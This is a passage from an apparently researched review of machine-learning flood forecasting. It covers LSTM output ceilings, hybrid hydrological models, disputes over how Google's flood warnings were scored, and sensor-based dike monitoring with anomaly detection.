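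Nobody has measured the river flow from an invented storm, so this test can show that a response is implausible but not how large the error is. The test also used rain at a single station as the average over a whole catchment, and a storm that heavy would normally come with different temperature and sunshine than the test used. The flattening was strongest where the predicted flow came close to 60 mm per day. In catchments where little of the rain runs off, the LSTM often predicted more flow than the hybrid did, and its predictions flattened much less.

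Few rivers come near such values. A cap of 60 mm per day would not affect the Rhine, which peaks at about 6 mm per day, but it matters for small, steep basins.

### How the gates block an extreme storm

Additional rain was not getting into the model's memory, even though much of the memory still had room. A full memory could also have explained the flattening, since tanh(cₜ) barely changes once cₜ is large, so Baste and colleagues counted how many of the 64 hidden numbers had a tanh(cₜ) above 0.9 or below −0.9. On the recorded wet days, between 19% and 58% did. In the one-day design storms, the share was between about 41% and 75%, and it hardly changed between the 50-year and 300-year storms. Even 1,000 mm of rain in one day did not fill the memory.

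The LSTM's equations limit how much it can add to its memory in a day. The amount added to each stored number is iₜ × gₜ, and neither factor can exceed 1 in size, so the number can grow by at most 1. A number that starts at zero can therefore reach a tanh of only 0.76 after one day, whatever the rainfall. Longer storms have more time to fill the memory, and the share of saturated numbers rose substantially in the three-day storms. It did not rise further in the five-day storms, which spread a similar total rainfall over more days.

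The gates can reduce the signal further. Suppose that, for one number in the memory, the new information is tanh(0.02 × rain) and the input gate is σ(2 − 0.02 × rain), with rain in millimetres. These weights are invented, but a real LSTM uses the same functions.

| Rain in a day | New information gₜ | Input gate iₜ | Added to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 200 mm | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
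| 300 mm | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 100 and 300 mm, the new information hardly changes because tanh is already near its limit, but the gate closes, so the 300 mm storm leaves less trace in the memory than the 100 mm storm. Training does little to correct the gate if the record has almost no days with 200 mm of rain.

Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day design storms, the input gate filtered out the rain or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory held about earlier conditions, so the model in effect lost the extra water.

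### Larger networks, more data and other remedies

The team then changed the network, the data and the training objective.

| Model | Ceiling (mm per day) | Highest output in design storms | Largest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hidden numbers, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 hidden numbers, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 hidden numbers, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
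| Hybrid model, Swiss data | none | 144 | 183 |

A larger hidden state and more rivers both helped, but the highest output rose much less than the ceiling did. Adding the US data more than doubled the number of basins and included a flood of 299 mm per day on the Medina River in Texas. The largest model's output still flattened as storms grew, and it peaked at 110 mm per day.

Changing the training objective had less effect. An extra penalty on the largest error raised the ceiling to about 101 mm per day, but the highest outputs did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75. Replacing tanh in the output step with a function with no upper limit made training unstable. A newer variant, the sLSTM, uses exponential gates that the team hoped would let more of the signal through, but it has stabilising terms of its own, and its ceiling was lower, at about 66 mm per day.

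Baste and colleagues could not tell which of several possible causes keeps the outputs low. The 66 days above the ceiling were about 0.01% of the training data, so fitting them better would improve the model little overall and might reduce accuracy on common flows. Extreme floods may also form differently, with water running over the surface instead of through the soil. Training on squared error tends to pull predictions of rare values towards the middle, as it does in AI weather models, and measurements of both rain and flow are least reliable in extremes. Since the ceiling comes from the trained weights, the team thinks better training could reduce the problem.

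Tran, Ivanov and Kim (2023), in *Data reformation*, tried to bring record floods inside the training range by changing what the model predicts. They borrowed the relative strength index from stock trading, where it measures how fast a price is rising or falling. Applied to a river, it compares the average daily rise (AR) with the average daily fall (AF) over a recent window:

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + AR/AF)

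The index lies between 0 and 100, so a record flood has an index value that the training data cover. The model predicts the index, and a reverse calculation converts it to flow. Tran and colleagues tested the method on 670 US basins and report accurate predictions of peaks up to 15 times larger than those in the training events. They also report that it did better in 433 basins than two LSTMs that did not use the index.

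The index makes extreme values easier to represent but harder to predict precisely. An index of 98 means that the average rise is 49 times the average fall, and an index of 99 means it is 99 times, so predicting 99 instead of 98 roughly doubles the predicted rise. Converting the index back to flow also requires the flow of the preceding days. Beyond the first day, the conversion has to use the model's own predictions, so an early error carries forward.

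### Tests that withhold the largest floods

An earlier, widely cited experiment was more favourable to learned models. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues trained an LSTM on 498 US basins, using only years in which the river stayed at or below its five-year flood. They then tested it on years with larger floods, alongside a conceptual model calibrated on the same training years and the process-based US National Water Model. The LSTM had the lowest average peak error in most classes of flood, and the team rejected the idea that data-driven models become unreliable in extreme events.

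The January 2023 *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) revised part of that result. The original code had started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, which put some data on the wrong side of the training–test split. In the corrected results, the LSTM and the conceptual model lost accuracy at a similar rate as floods became rarer. The National Water Model did better than both for floods of 25 years and rarer, but it had an advantage because its calibration did not leave out the extreme years. The LSTM still beat the conceptual model, so it predicted unseen floods at least as well as a simple model with the same data.

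*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 531 basins and 34 years of records, and added a hybrid of the same design as the one in the Swiss study. For floods above the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid differed less than reruns of the same model with new random starting weights. For floods above the 100-year level, the median error in the peak was close to 60% for every model, including plain HBV.

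These findings are consistent with the Swiss ones, and the hydrologist Daniel Klotz is an author of every LSTM study described so far in this section except Tran's. The two kinds of test measure different things. A withheld-flood test compares predictions with real measurements, but it leaves out training data that a forecaster would use. It also sets the threshold for a test flood separately for each river. A five-year flood in a wet coastal basin can be larger, in millimetres per day, than a 100-year flood on the plains, so the training data from all the basins already includes flows as large as many of the test floods. The test therefore largely measures whether the model can apply what it learned from wet basins to dry ones, which LSTMs do well. For design storms in the wettest catchments, the model has no wetter basin to learn from.

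The locations of the LSTM's errors support this reading. Its ceiling in the withheld-flood test was 83.9 mm per day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. It did worse than the hybrid on floods above the 100-year level in a cluster of rainy basins in the Pacific Northwest. In seven of the ten basins with the largest errors there, the river's flow had exceeded the LSTM's ceiling.

*Beyond Observed Extremes*, a preprint by Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025), compared three hydrological models, an LSTM and three hybrids in more than 400 Central European catchments. The LSTM beat the hydrological models overall and the hybrids reduced the errors further, but all the models tended to underestimate peaks, by more than 50% for unprecedented floods. Unlike the HBV hybrids, these hybrids feed quantities from a hydrological model into a learned model, which calculates the final flow and so probably still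 has a ceiling on its predictions.

### What hybrid models gain and lose

A hybrid of an LSTM and the HBV hydrological model has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, because its stores can hold any amount of water and whatever does not evaporate must eventually flow out. Baste and colleagues observed that the LSTM component also saturates in extreme storms, but this only stops the HBV parameters from changing further. Water still moves through the stores, so the predicted flow keeps rising with the rain.

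The same structure causes errors that a plain LSTM can avoid. If a rain gauge network regularly records too little rain, an LSTM can learn to predict more flow than the recorded rain could produce, while a hybrid that conserves water cannot. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found two large Oregon floods in which more water left the basin than the recorded rain had supplied. Either the records were too low or snowmelt contributed water that HBV's simple snow routine missed. In four Swiss catchments, the hybrid got the timing right, but its predicted volume drifted steadily away from the measured volume over the years.

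Making a model conserve water does not by itself prevent it from underestimating record floods. Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM with a built-in water balance, which they expected to help in storms larger than any in training, but in their original results it predicted those floods less well than the plain LSTM. A hybrid also needs equations that describe the right processes. In HBV, all water passes through stores that release it gradually, so rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it has no fast route. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues blame this for some badly underestimated floods where the recorded rain was ample, and for the hybrid's weaker results in the dry centre of the United States. They suggested adding a fast route.

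Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, have since built a hybrid with such a fast channel. It runs HBV hour by hour in more than 800,000 small areas and routes the water down the river network, with neural networks setting the parameters of both steps. Adding the fast channel left overall scores almost unchanged but lowered peak errors for floods of every rarity, most of all sharp floods in small, dry basins. An overall score such as NSE can thus fail to reflect an improvement that matters a great deal in a flash flood.

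On a shared set of mostly smaller US basins, the hybrid's median hourly NSE was 0.710, slightly below the 0.726 of an hourly LSTM. For floods above the 100-year level, the hybrid's median peak error was roughly 39%, compared with 59.4% for the LSTM. Its median timing error was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM. This is the strongest published result for hybrids on rare floods, but the hybrid used newer and finer rainfall data than the LSTM, which may explain some of the gain.

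The comparison with the current National Water Model is fairer because both models used the same weather data. Across 2,831 gauges, the hybrid had a median hourly NSE of 0.683, compared with 0.461 for the National Water Model. Yang and colleagues also counted how many floods with return periods of 50 years or more each model captured, meaning that the predicted peak was within 20% of the measured peak and within three hours of it. The hybrid captured 33% more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159% more than an LSTM system built for operational use. The count includes only floods that at least one model captured, so it does not show how many all of them missed. The LSTM system is also a weak baseline, with a median NSE of 0.359.

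The hybrid's median NSE falls to 0.343 in the most arid basins, and the team left out gauges on rivers draining more than 50,000 square kilometres. The hybrid estimates flow for every stretch of river, but nobody has yet tested those estimates at places without gauges. It also does not model how people operate reservoirs.

### Dams, breaches and lost gauges

All these tests give the models recorded or synthetic weather and assume that only the weather changes in the basin. In a major flood, people and debris change the river too. Dam operators may release water before a storm to make room in the reservoir, which raises the river on a dry day. A dike breach lowers the peak downstream and floods land that the forecast showed as dry. A bridge blocked by trees raises the water level upstream even if the discharge stays the same.

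Reservoir releases and breaches are not in the weather record. Google's model receives a basin's reservoir volume as a fixed number, so it can learn how dammed rivers behave on average but not what an operator decided that morning. A process-based model can represent a release or a breach if someone enters it in time, but otherwise it makes the same mistake.

The Texas flood of 4 July 2025 shows several of these problems together in a process-based system, the National Water Model. *Rise of the Guadalupe River* (Baruah, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's forecasts with what happened. At Hunt, the river peaked at about 8,260 cubic metres per second at 5:05 a.m., nearly twice the estimated 500-year flood. The forecast for 5 a.m. reached only the ten-year level. Maps based on that forecast showed 19 flooded buildings around Hunt, while a map reconstructed from high-water marks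 showed 133.

Baruah and colleagues name two main causes. The rain forecast was too low and put the heaviest rain in the wrong place, and that place changed from one run to the next. Then the gauge near Hunt stopped reporting as the river rose. The National Water Model uses gauge readings to correct its errors, so without the Hunt readings the error persisted and spread downstream. The team also found that the maps showed too little flooding below dams, probably in part because the model represented dam releases poorly.

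A learned model given the same rain forecast would have had the same first problem. It would have had the second only if it relied on live gauges, like the Roer model, which stopped working during the 2021 Limburg floods. Google's version 2 uses no live flow measurements, so it can keep running when gauges fail, but it cannot use gauge readings to correct its forecasts.

Studies of single disasters give mixed evidence on how well learned models predict record floods. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM extrapolated well to the flood from Hurricane Harvey, given suitable training settings and a good choice of rain gauges, but this is only one flood. AIFL's successful forecast for Straimont is weak evidence about record floods, because that flood's 27 mm per day was far below the ceilings in the Swiss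 and US experiments.

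## How accurate the forecasts are for rare floods

A forecast that puts a flood peak 30% too low can still lead to the right warning if the predicted flow exceeds the warning threshold. A model with a high NSE can miss most of the floods people care about. Hydrologists judge a warning system by counting its warnings and comparing them with the floods that occurred.

### From a flow forecast to a warning

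The Dutch warning service for the Rhine bases its warnings on fixed water levels at Lobith. A global system cannot do that everywhere, because on many rivers nobody has recorded which flows flood which streets. Instead, it warns when the forecast exceeds the flow for a chosen return period, such as the flow the river reaches once in 20 years on average.

Alfieri, Zsoter and colleagues (2019), in *Range-dependent thresholds for global flood early warning*, explain how GloFAS, the EU's global flood service, can find that flow without a gauge. They run a river model over decades of reconstructed weather and fit a Gumbel distribution, a common curve for yearly maxima, to the simulated peaks. The threshold for a return period of T years is then

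x = u − α ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

where u sets the general level of the yearly maxima and α their spread. For a river with u = 10 and α = 3 mm per day, the formula gives 11.1 mm per day for the 2-year flood, 14.5 for the 5-year flood, 18.9 for the 20-year flood and 23.8 for the 100-year flood. GloFAS forecasts the flow many times with slightly different weather, and flags the stretches of river where the chance of passing a threshold is high enough. It has thresholds at 1.5, 2, 5 and 20 years.

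Whether a 20-year flow harms anyone depends on the local defences, which may be designed for anything from a 2-year flood to one of several thousand years. The flow threshold for a given return period depends on which years are in the record. On the Congo, a simulation starting in 1997 gave clearly lower thresholds than a longer one because it missed several extreme floods between 1986 and 1996. Alfieri and colleagues expect large uncertainty for any return period longer than the record.

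### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning followed by a flood is a hit, a flood without a warning is a miss, and a warning without a flood is a false alarm. Forecasters combine the three counts into two ratios and an average of them:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a river floods 10 times and the system issues 8 warnings, 4 of them correct, the precision is 50%, the recall 40% and the F1 score 0.44. F1 stays close to the lower of the two ratios. A system that issued one correct warning in a period with 50 floods would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 2% and an F1 of only 0.04.

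These formulas leave out days with neither a flood nor a warning. If they included those days, a system that never warned would look excellent, since it would be right on 99.99% of the days in a 30-year record with a single one-day flood.

### Google's claim for version 1

Google's main claim about flood warnings concerns version 1 of its model. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model predicted floods up to five days ahead about as reliably, measured by F1 score, as GloFAS estimated the current day's flow.

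Google researchers divided 5,680 gauges into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained without that group's flow records. They also left out of training all data from within a year of the test dates. For nowcasts of 2-year floods, Google's model had a better F1 score than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. For 10-year floods, it was better at 49% and tied at about a quarter.

The model's five-day forecasts had a significantly better F1 score than GloFAS nowcasts for 1-year floods, and the scores were not significantly different for 2-year and 5-year floods. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges and years. Nearing and colleagues used nowcasts because there was no full-year archive of past forecasts from the current version of GloFAS.

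The scores were modest. For 5-year floods, the model's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for GloFAS. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.21 means that about four in five warnings are false and about four in five floods come without a warning. Nearing and colleagues had shown that the model was better than the leading global system, but they had not shown that people could rely on its warnings. By then, Google had put the model into a public service covering more than 80 countries.

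Users on a river without a gauge cannot check the warnings they get, so Nearing and colleagues also tested whether a second model could predict from maps of climate and terrain where the forecasts would be good. It correctly sorted gauges into above-average and below-average F1 scores about 73% of the time. It was much worse at identifying where GloFAS would be better, wrongly picking Google's model in 70% of those places.

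### The 2026 reassessment

In *When are AI models ready for deployment*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reused the published model runs and scoring code but changed two of the scoring rules. Two of the team work for the flood forecasting services of Alberta and Manitoba.

Nearing and colleagues calculated the return-period thresholds twice for each gauge, once from the measured flow and once from the model's simulated flow. They counted a hit if each flow passed its own threshold within two days of the other. Li and colleagues used the measured threshold for both flows and required both to pass it on the same day. They also scored 50-year and 100-year floods, where Nearing and colleagues had stopped at 10 years. Li and colleagues pooled the events from all gauges because such floods are too rare to score gauge by gauge.

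| Nowcasts by version 1 | 10-year floods | 50-year floods | 100-year floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, original rules | 34% | 21% | 14% |
| Precision, original rules | 32% | 21% | 17% |
| Recall, measured threshold and same day | under 6% | under 5% | under 6% |
| Precision, measured threshold and same day | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Even under the original rules, Google's model missed 66% of 10-year floods, 79% of 50-year floods and 86% of 100-year floods. These are nowcasts, so forecasts several days ahead would presumably do worse. The model still outperformed GloFAS under either kind of threshold.

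Li and colleagues conclude that people who use the warnings to decide on evacuation risk being misinformed. They read the Nature paper's phrases "accurate and timely warnings" and "reliability in predicting extreme riverine events" as claims about the model. In the paper's abstract, the first phrase describes what flood protection needs, and the second appears in a sentence that compares the model with GloFAS. But the title presents the work as prediction of extreme floods, and 10-year floods are a weak basis for that.

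Much the same team, Razavi, Li and colleagues (2025), was harsher in an earlier conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models*, which described the scoring as having critical flaws that inflate the model's skill. In the journal article, Li and colleagues accept that thresholds from a model's own record are legitimate for some purposes. They thank Nearing's team for comments on a draft, but Google does not appear to have published a reply.

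### Thresholds from the model or from the river

Setting the warning threshold from the model's own simulated record corrects for a consistent error in its predictions. Suppose a model always predicts 70% of the true flow on the river above, where the measured 20-year flood is 18.9 mm per day. Its simulated yearly maxima are also 30% too low, so its own 20-year threshold is 13.2 mm per day. When a real flood of 20 mm per day arrives, the model predicts 14, which exceeds 13.2, and the system correctly warns of a 20-year flood. Against thresholds from the measured record, the same forecast does not reach even the 5-year level, and the flood counts as a miss.

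GloFAS has long worked this way, and two of the ECMWF scientists behind the 2019 GloFAS study, Shaun Harrigan and Christel Prudhomme, also co-wrote Google's paper. Where a river has no gauge, there is no measured threshold. Li and colleagues respond that developers who want people to trust a model on ungauged rivers must first show that it works where measurements exist. They are right, but the scores they set out to correct come from models trained without records from the test gauges. Those scores therefore already measure how well the models do on ungauged rivers, and a model trained on the local records would probably do better.

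The measured threshold is the stricter test of whether the predicted flow is right, which is what matters most for some decisions. A dike manager needs to know how much water is coming, and a prediction of 14 mm per day is badly wrong if 20 arrives, however high it ranks among the model's other predictions. Separate thresholds can also turn an accurate forecast into a false alarm or a miss. Li and colleagues sketch a case in which the modelled and measured flows are almost identical, but the two thresholds differ slightly and the flood exceeds only one of them.

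Dividing the pooled recall by the pooled precision gives the number of warnings per real flood, provided both ratios count events in the same way. Under the original rules, the system issued about 0.8 warnings for every 100-year flood. With the measured threshold and the same-day rule, it issued between four and twelve, allowing for rounding. A model that only underestimated large floods would issue too few warnings, so version 1 must have greatly overestimated flow at some gauges, often enough to pass the measured 100-year level repeatedly. The model's own thresholds remove much of this error from the warnings but not from the predicted flow.

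Adjusted thresholds cannot correct errors that change with the size of the flood. If a model's output levels off near its maximum, it predicts nearly the same flow for a 50-year and a 100-year flood, and no threshold separates them reliably. This may partly explain why recall under the original rules falls from 34% to 14% as the floods get rarer.

A threshold also has to match the lead time. Alfieri and colleagues calculated separate 20-year thresholds for each week of a six-week forecast. A single threshold based on reconstructed weather agreed with all six at only 27% of river points, and at 44% it disagreed from the first week. They propose using a separate threshold for each week, but they only compared simulations with each other and left testing against real floods for later. An earlier study they cite tried thresholds closer to the forecasts and found only a marginal gain in detecting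 floods.

### The same day or within two days

When Li and colleagues kept the model's own thresholds and changed only the timing rule, the median F1 for 5-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. So more than half of the score depended on forecasts that put the flood on the wrong day.

Nearing and colleagues gave no reason for the two-day window, but some tolerance is defensible. The model predicts daily averages, so a river that rises around midnight can pass a threshold on one date in the model and on the next date at the gauge. On a large river, a flood wave may take a week to pass, and a forecast that is a day off is still useful. Under the same-day rule, a forecast one day early counts as both a miss and a false alarm, as if the model had predicted a flood that never came and missed one that did.

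A two-day tolerance is far too generous on a small river. The original rule counts a nowcast as a hit even if it reports a flood today when the water came two days ago, though such a nowcast is useless to the people it was meant for. Li and colleagues stress that this tolerance is unrelated to lead time. A warning issued two days ahead is valuable, but with a two-day error in the predicted date, a flood forecast for Friday may come on Wednesday.

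Neither rule distinguishes early warnings from late ones, although the consequences differ greatly. If the flood comes a day later than forecast, people have waited for a day in a shelter, but if it comes a day earlier, they may still be at home. A window that accepted early warnings and rejected late ones, and that was wider for large rivers than for small ones, would be closer to what emergency services need. Li and colleagues tested only a two-day window and no window.

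### Which floods and which competitor

Li and colleagues also dispute the decision to stop at 10-year floods, because emergency plans in Zambia and parts of Europe start at the 20-year level, and because some decisions, such as whom to evacuate first and which infrastructure to protect, depend on the size of the flood. The case for stopping at 10 years is that emergency plans tend to start at fairly low levels, so once a warning is out it matters less whether a 20-year or a 50-year flood is coming. Stopping there also leaves enough events at each gauge to calculate a score.

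GloFAS was the obvious system to compare with Google's, since Li and colleagues describe it as the only openly available global system that is operational and physics-based. But a national service choosing between forecasts would compare Google's with its own local model, which often does better than a global one. Li and colleagues also recommend testing against regional systems, including GEOGLOWS, which Google included when it evaluated version 2.

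### Why most warnings of a 100-year flood are false

Li and colleagues report "false positive rates" of 93%, 98% and 99% for 10-, 50- and 100-year floods. These figures are the share of warnings that were false, or 100% minus the precision. In statistics, "false positive rate" usually means the share of non-flood cases in which the system warned. By that definition, one day-long false alarm at a gauge in 30 years is a rate of about 0.01%, and a rate of 99% would mean that the model warned of a 100-year flood nearly every day.

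Low precision is hard to avoid when floods are very rare. If a system covered 1,000 gauges with 30 years of records each, caught half of the floods, and gave one false alarm per gauge over the whole period, it would give 1,000 false alarms. Most of its alarms would then be false if the records contained fewer than 2,000 floods.

| Return period | Floods | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
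| 2 years | 15,000 | 7,500 | 1,000 | 88% |
| 10 years | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 100 years | 300 | 150 | 1,000 | 13% |

The system is equally good in all three rows, and only the number of floods changes. For half of its warnings of 100-year floods to be right, it could give only one false alarm per gauge in 200 years.

Whether a precision of 13% is good enough depends on what people do with the warning. If moving cars and livestock costs a tenth of the damage it prevents, acting on warnings saves money on average when more than one in ten is correct. At a precision of 1%, the damage prevented has to be more than a hundred times the cost. Li and colleagues point out that people also stop responding after enough false alarms.

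Some of these false alarms are also useful warnings of smaller floods. A warning of a 100-year flood counts as false if a 60-year flood arrives, although anyone who acted on it would be glad to have done so. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the false warnings preceded a smaller flood.

Rarity does not explain the low recall, however, because recall depends only on the floods that happened. In the example above, a recall of 6% means catching 18 of the 300 floods. A precision of 1% then means about 1,800 warnings. That is fewer than two false warnings per gauge in 30 years, but nearly all of the largest floods would come without a warning that they would be that large.

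The estimates for 100-year floods also rest on few events. Only about 260 of the 5,065 gauges that Li and colleagues scored had one. If each of these had a single flood, a recall of 6% corresponds to about 16 hits. Records in Google's dataset average about 27 years, so around 1,200 gauges would be expected to have a 100-year flood. The shortfall is probably because the threshold is estimated from the same short record that contains the flood, and one very large flood can raise the threshold so much that the flood no longer counts as a 100-year event. Some of the disagreement about hits and misses therefore comes from uncertainty in the threshold.

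### Flood scores for version 2

These results are all for version 1. Cohen and colleagues published no precision, recall or F1 for version 2, which Google's Flood Hub now uses. They say they limited the evaluation to a few of the available measures to keep it manageable, and they invite readers to apply others to the public model runs.

In the public review of the preprint by Cohen and colleagues, Konold and Schulz point out that Google's own 2024 paper scored 1-, 2-, 5- and 10-year floods, so the new evaluation is a step back in this respect. They ask for the error in the height and timing of peaks, scores by return period, and three measures of threshold warnings: the share of floods detected (recall), the share of warnings that were false, and the critical success index. This index is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so like F1 it ignores days with neither a flood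 nor a warning.

Dai Yamazaki, one of the two reviewers, asks for less and would accept a statement that false alarms, missed events and peak heights remain untested. The other reviewer, Wenzhong Li (not Kailong Li, the reassessment's lead author), objects to the name "flood forecasting system". Google's operational service also checks incoming data, maps the flooded area and sends alerts, and he asks whether the evaluation covers any of this, including how the service sets its flood thresholds. Knowing how the thresholds are set would also help settle the dispute over version 1. If the service bases its warnings on thresholds from the model's own record, the original scores are closer to what users experience, and the stricter scores mainly measure how far the predicted flows are from the real ones.

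Because GraphCast produces smoothed weather forecasts, the choice of threshold matters more for version 2. If predicted peaks shrink as the lead time grows, a fixed threshold will miss more floods at seven days than at one, even when the model has the right storm on the right day. Separate thresholds for each lead time, as Alfieri and colleagues proposed for GloFAS, could restore many of the missed warnings, though the predicted flow would still be too low.

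The public model runs would allow a useful test of forecasts for moderately rare floods. The evaluation covers 1,222 shared gauges over eight years, a record that should contain about 980 ten-year floods but only about 100 hundred-year floods. As of 3 November 2026, Google had published no flood scores in the discussion.

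## Monitoring dikes with sensors and learned models

Water managers can foresee overflow fairly easily by comparing the forecast water level with the height of the dike. Other dike failures start inside the soil, where nobody can see them, so water boards bury sensors in some of their dikes. Since about 2010, researchers have tested learned models that check the sensor readings for signs of weakness.

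### How dikes fail

*Time-Frequency Methods for Structural Health Monitoring* (Pyayt, Kozionov, Mokhov and colleagues, 2014) cites a historical study of the causes of 1,735 dike failures in the Netherlands between 1134 and 2006. Erosion of the inner slope, on the land side, caused 67% of them, typically because water or waves came over the top and washed away the cover. Drifting ice caused 11%, sliding of the inner slope 5% and erosion beneath the dike about 1%. Dikes are much higher today than for most of that period, so overflow is probably a smaller share of the risk now. Overtopping accounts for 34% of US dam failures, and seepage and the erosion it causes account for 20%.

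A slope slides when the soil's strength along some surface inside it can no longer hold up the weight above. Most of that strength is friction between the grains, and pore pressure, the pressure of the water between them, pushes the grains apart. Engineers calculate the strength as

s = c + (σ − u) tan φ

where c is the soil's cohesion, σ the pressure from the soil above, u the pore pressure and φ the friction angle. With c = 3 kilopascals (kPa), σ = 60 kPa and φ = 30°, a pore pressure of 20 kPa leaves a strength of 26 kPa. If the pore pressure rises to 35 kPa, equivalent to another 1.5 metres of water, the strength drops to 17 kPa. A slope that needs 20 kPa to stay in place then slides.

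A dike's factor of safety, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, is not always lowest when the water is highest. Simm, Jordan and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting sensor measurements in dikes*, calculated a factor of about 1.2 for a tidal river dike in Boston, England, when the river was high. The factor was lower at low water because the river no longer pressed against the slope.

Piping, or erosion beneath a dike, starts when water seeps through a sand layer under the dike and wells up on the land side. If the difference in water level is large enough, the flow carries sand with it, and a channel grows back towards the river until the dike sinks into it. Researchers build full-size dikes and make them fail, including by piping, at the IJkdijk, a field laboratory in the north-east of the Netherlands. *Dijkmonitoring* (de Vries, ter Brake et al., 2013) reports that the clay dikes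 tested there in 2009 gave way at a difference of 1.75 to 2.3 metres. A dike with a sand core can also fail when the core fills with water and the wet sand flows out at the foot of the slope.

### What sensors can measure

STOWA's *Sensors*, a fact sheet written before the IJkdijk tests of 2012, matches instruments to the failures they help detect.

| Quantity | Instrument | Failures it helps detect |
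|---|---|---|
| Pore pressure | Pressure gauge in the soil | Sliding, piping, a saturated core, overflow |
| Movement | Tilt sensor, strain in a fibre-optic cable, satellite | Mainly sliding |
| Temperature | Fibre-optic cable, thermal camera | Piping |

Temperature reveals seepage because river water is usually warmer or colder than the soil. In spring and autumn their temperatures are nearly equal, so the German company GTC Kappelmeyer heats its cable with an electric current and records how much each stretch warms up. Seeping water carries heat away, so the cable warms less at a leak than in the dry soil beside it. Tilt may be a better signal of a sliding slope. *Numerical prediction of the IJkDijk trial embankment failure*, which analyses an earlier test, reports that tilt measurements were the simplest way to detect the start of the slide.

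Satellites measure deformation over long stretches of dike, but only about once every two weeks, so they are better for tracking slow settlement than changes during a storm. Drones and cameras photograph the surface, and algorithms can analyze the images. The water board HHNK, for example, has an algorithm that detects cracks, and *Machine Learning for Flood Resiliency* (Uddameri and Hernandez) describes research on image-recognition networks for assessing failures of levees and flood walls.

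### Two ways to learn what is normal

Training a model to distinguish failing dikes from healthy ones would require many examples of both, but almost no dike has failed with sensors in it. Pyayt's 2014 doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Data-driven methods in application to flood defence systems monitoring and analysis*, therefore treats monitoring as anomaly detection. The model is trained only on readings from a healthy dike and raises an alarm when new readings differ.

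One method predicts a sensor's reading from the outside water level and recent rain, and raises an alarm when the measurement differs too much from the prediction. The inputs can also be readings from other sensors. Pyayt, Mokhov and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven modelling for flood defence structure analysis*, used a linear model and a small neural network to learn how one sensor's readings depend on another's.

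The other method learns the region in which normal combinations of readings lie and flags anything outside it. The UrbanFlood project, described below, used an algorithm called Neural Clouds, which groups the training readings into clusters and fits a smooth surface over them. The surface gives every new reading a confidence value between 1 (normal) and 0 (abnormal). A simplified version is

confidence = exp(−d² / 2w²)

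where d is the distance from the new reading to the nearest cluster centre and w sets how far normal readings may stray.

Suppose that the outside water level ranged from 0 to 2 metres during training, and that the pore pressure, in metres of water, was always about 0.5 plus half the outside level. Suppose also that there is a cluster centre at every half metre of outside level and that w is 0.5 metres.

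| Situation | Outside water | Measured pressure | Predicted pressure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1.2 m | 1.05 m | 1.10 m | 0.92 |
| High pressure at low water | 0 m | 1.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 |
| Sound dike in a record flood | 3.5 m | 2.25 m | 2.25 m | below 0.01 |

Both methods catch the high pressure at low water, which might come from a blocked drain. A fixed alarm limit of 2 metres would miss it, since 1.5 metres is normal when the river is high. In the record flood, however, the region method raises an alarm although the dike behaves as before, because its training data contain no such combination. The prediction method raises no alarm, which is correct only if the old relationship still holds at 3.5 metres.

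On a tidal river, the delay between pressure sensors is another clue to a dike's condition. The tide raises the pressure near the water first and deeper in the dike later. *Time-Frequency Methods for Structural Health Monitoring* reports a stable delay of about 1 hour and 40 minutes between two sensors in the Boston dike. A change in the delay might mean that the soil between them has eroded. But Simm and colleagues saw no significant lag between the tide and the pressures in the same dike. They concluded that the sensors were registering the soil's elastic response to the changing river level rather than seepage. If so, the delay would be weaker evidence about leaks. The technique needs a regular rise and fall in water level, so it cannot help on a river without tides.

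### UrbanFlood and LiveDike

UrbanFlood, a European research project that started in December 2009, put sensors in two dikes in Amsterdam, one in Boston and one on the German Rhine. At the Stammerdijk in Amsterdam, the team three times placed a heavy load on the dike and then removed it. Simm and colleagues report that Neural Clouds, trained on about two weeks of normal readings, gave confidence values near 0 while the load was there and near 1 otherwise. This was an easy test, because a sudden heavy load tilts the sensors much more abruptly than slow weakening would.

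*Time-Frequency Methods for Structural Health Monitoring* describes three real anomalies to which the project's method was applied. At a leaking German dam, a cable recorded a drop in temperature between 74 and 163 metres along its length. The method flagged only the stretch from 150 to 160 metres, near one edge of the cold section, possibly because it looks for abrupt changes along the cable. On the Rhine, it flagged a harmless patch of dry soil about 15 metres wide. In Boston, the delay between two sensors showed that one of them had been faulty since late December 2011.

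Of the three anomalies, only the dam leak was a danger. The papers describe selected episodes like these but don't report how many false alarms occur per year of ordinary monitoring, which a water board would need to know before relying on the system.

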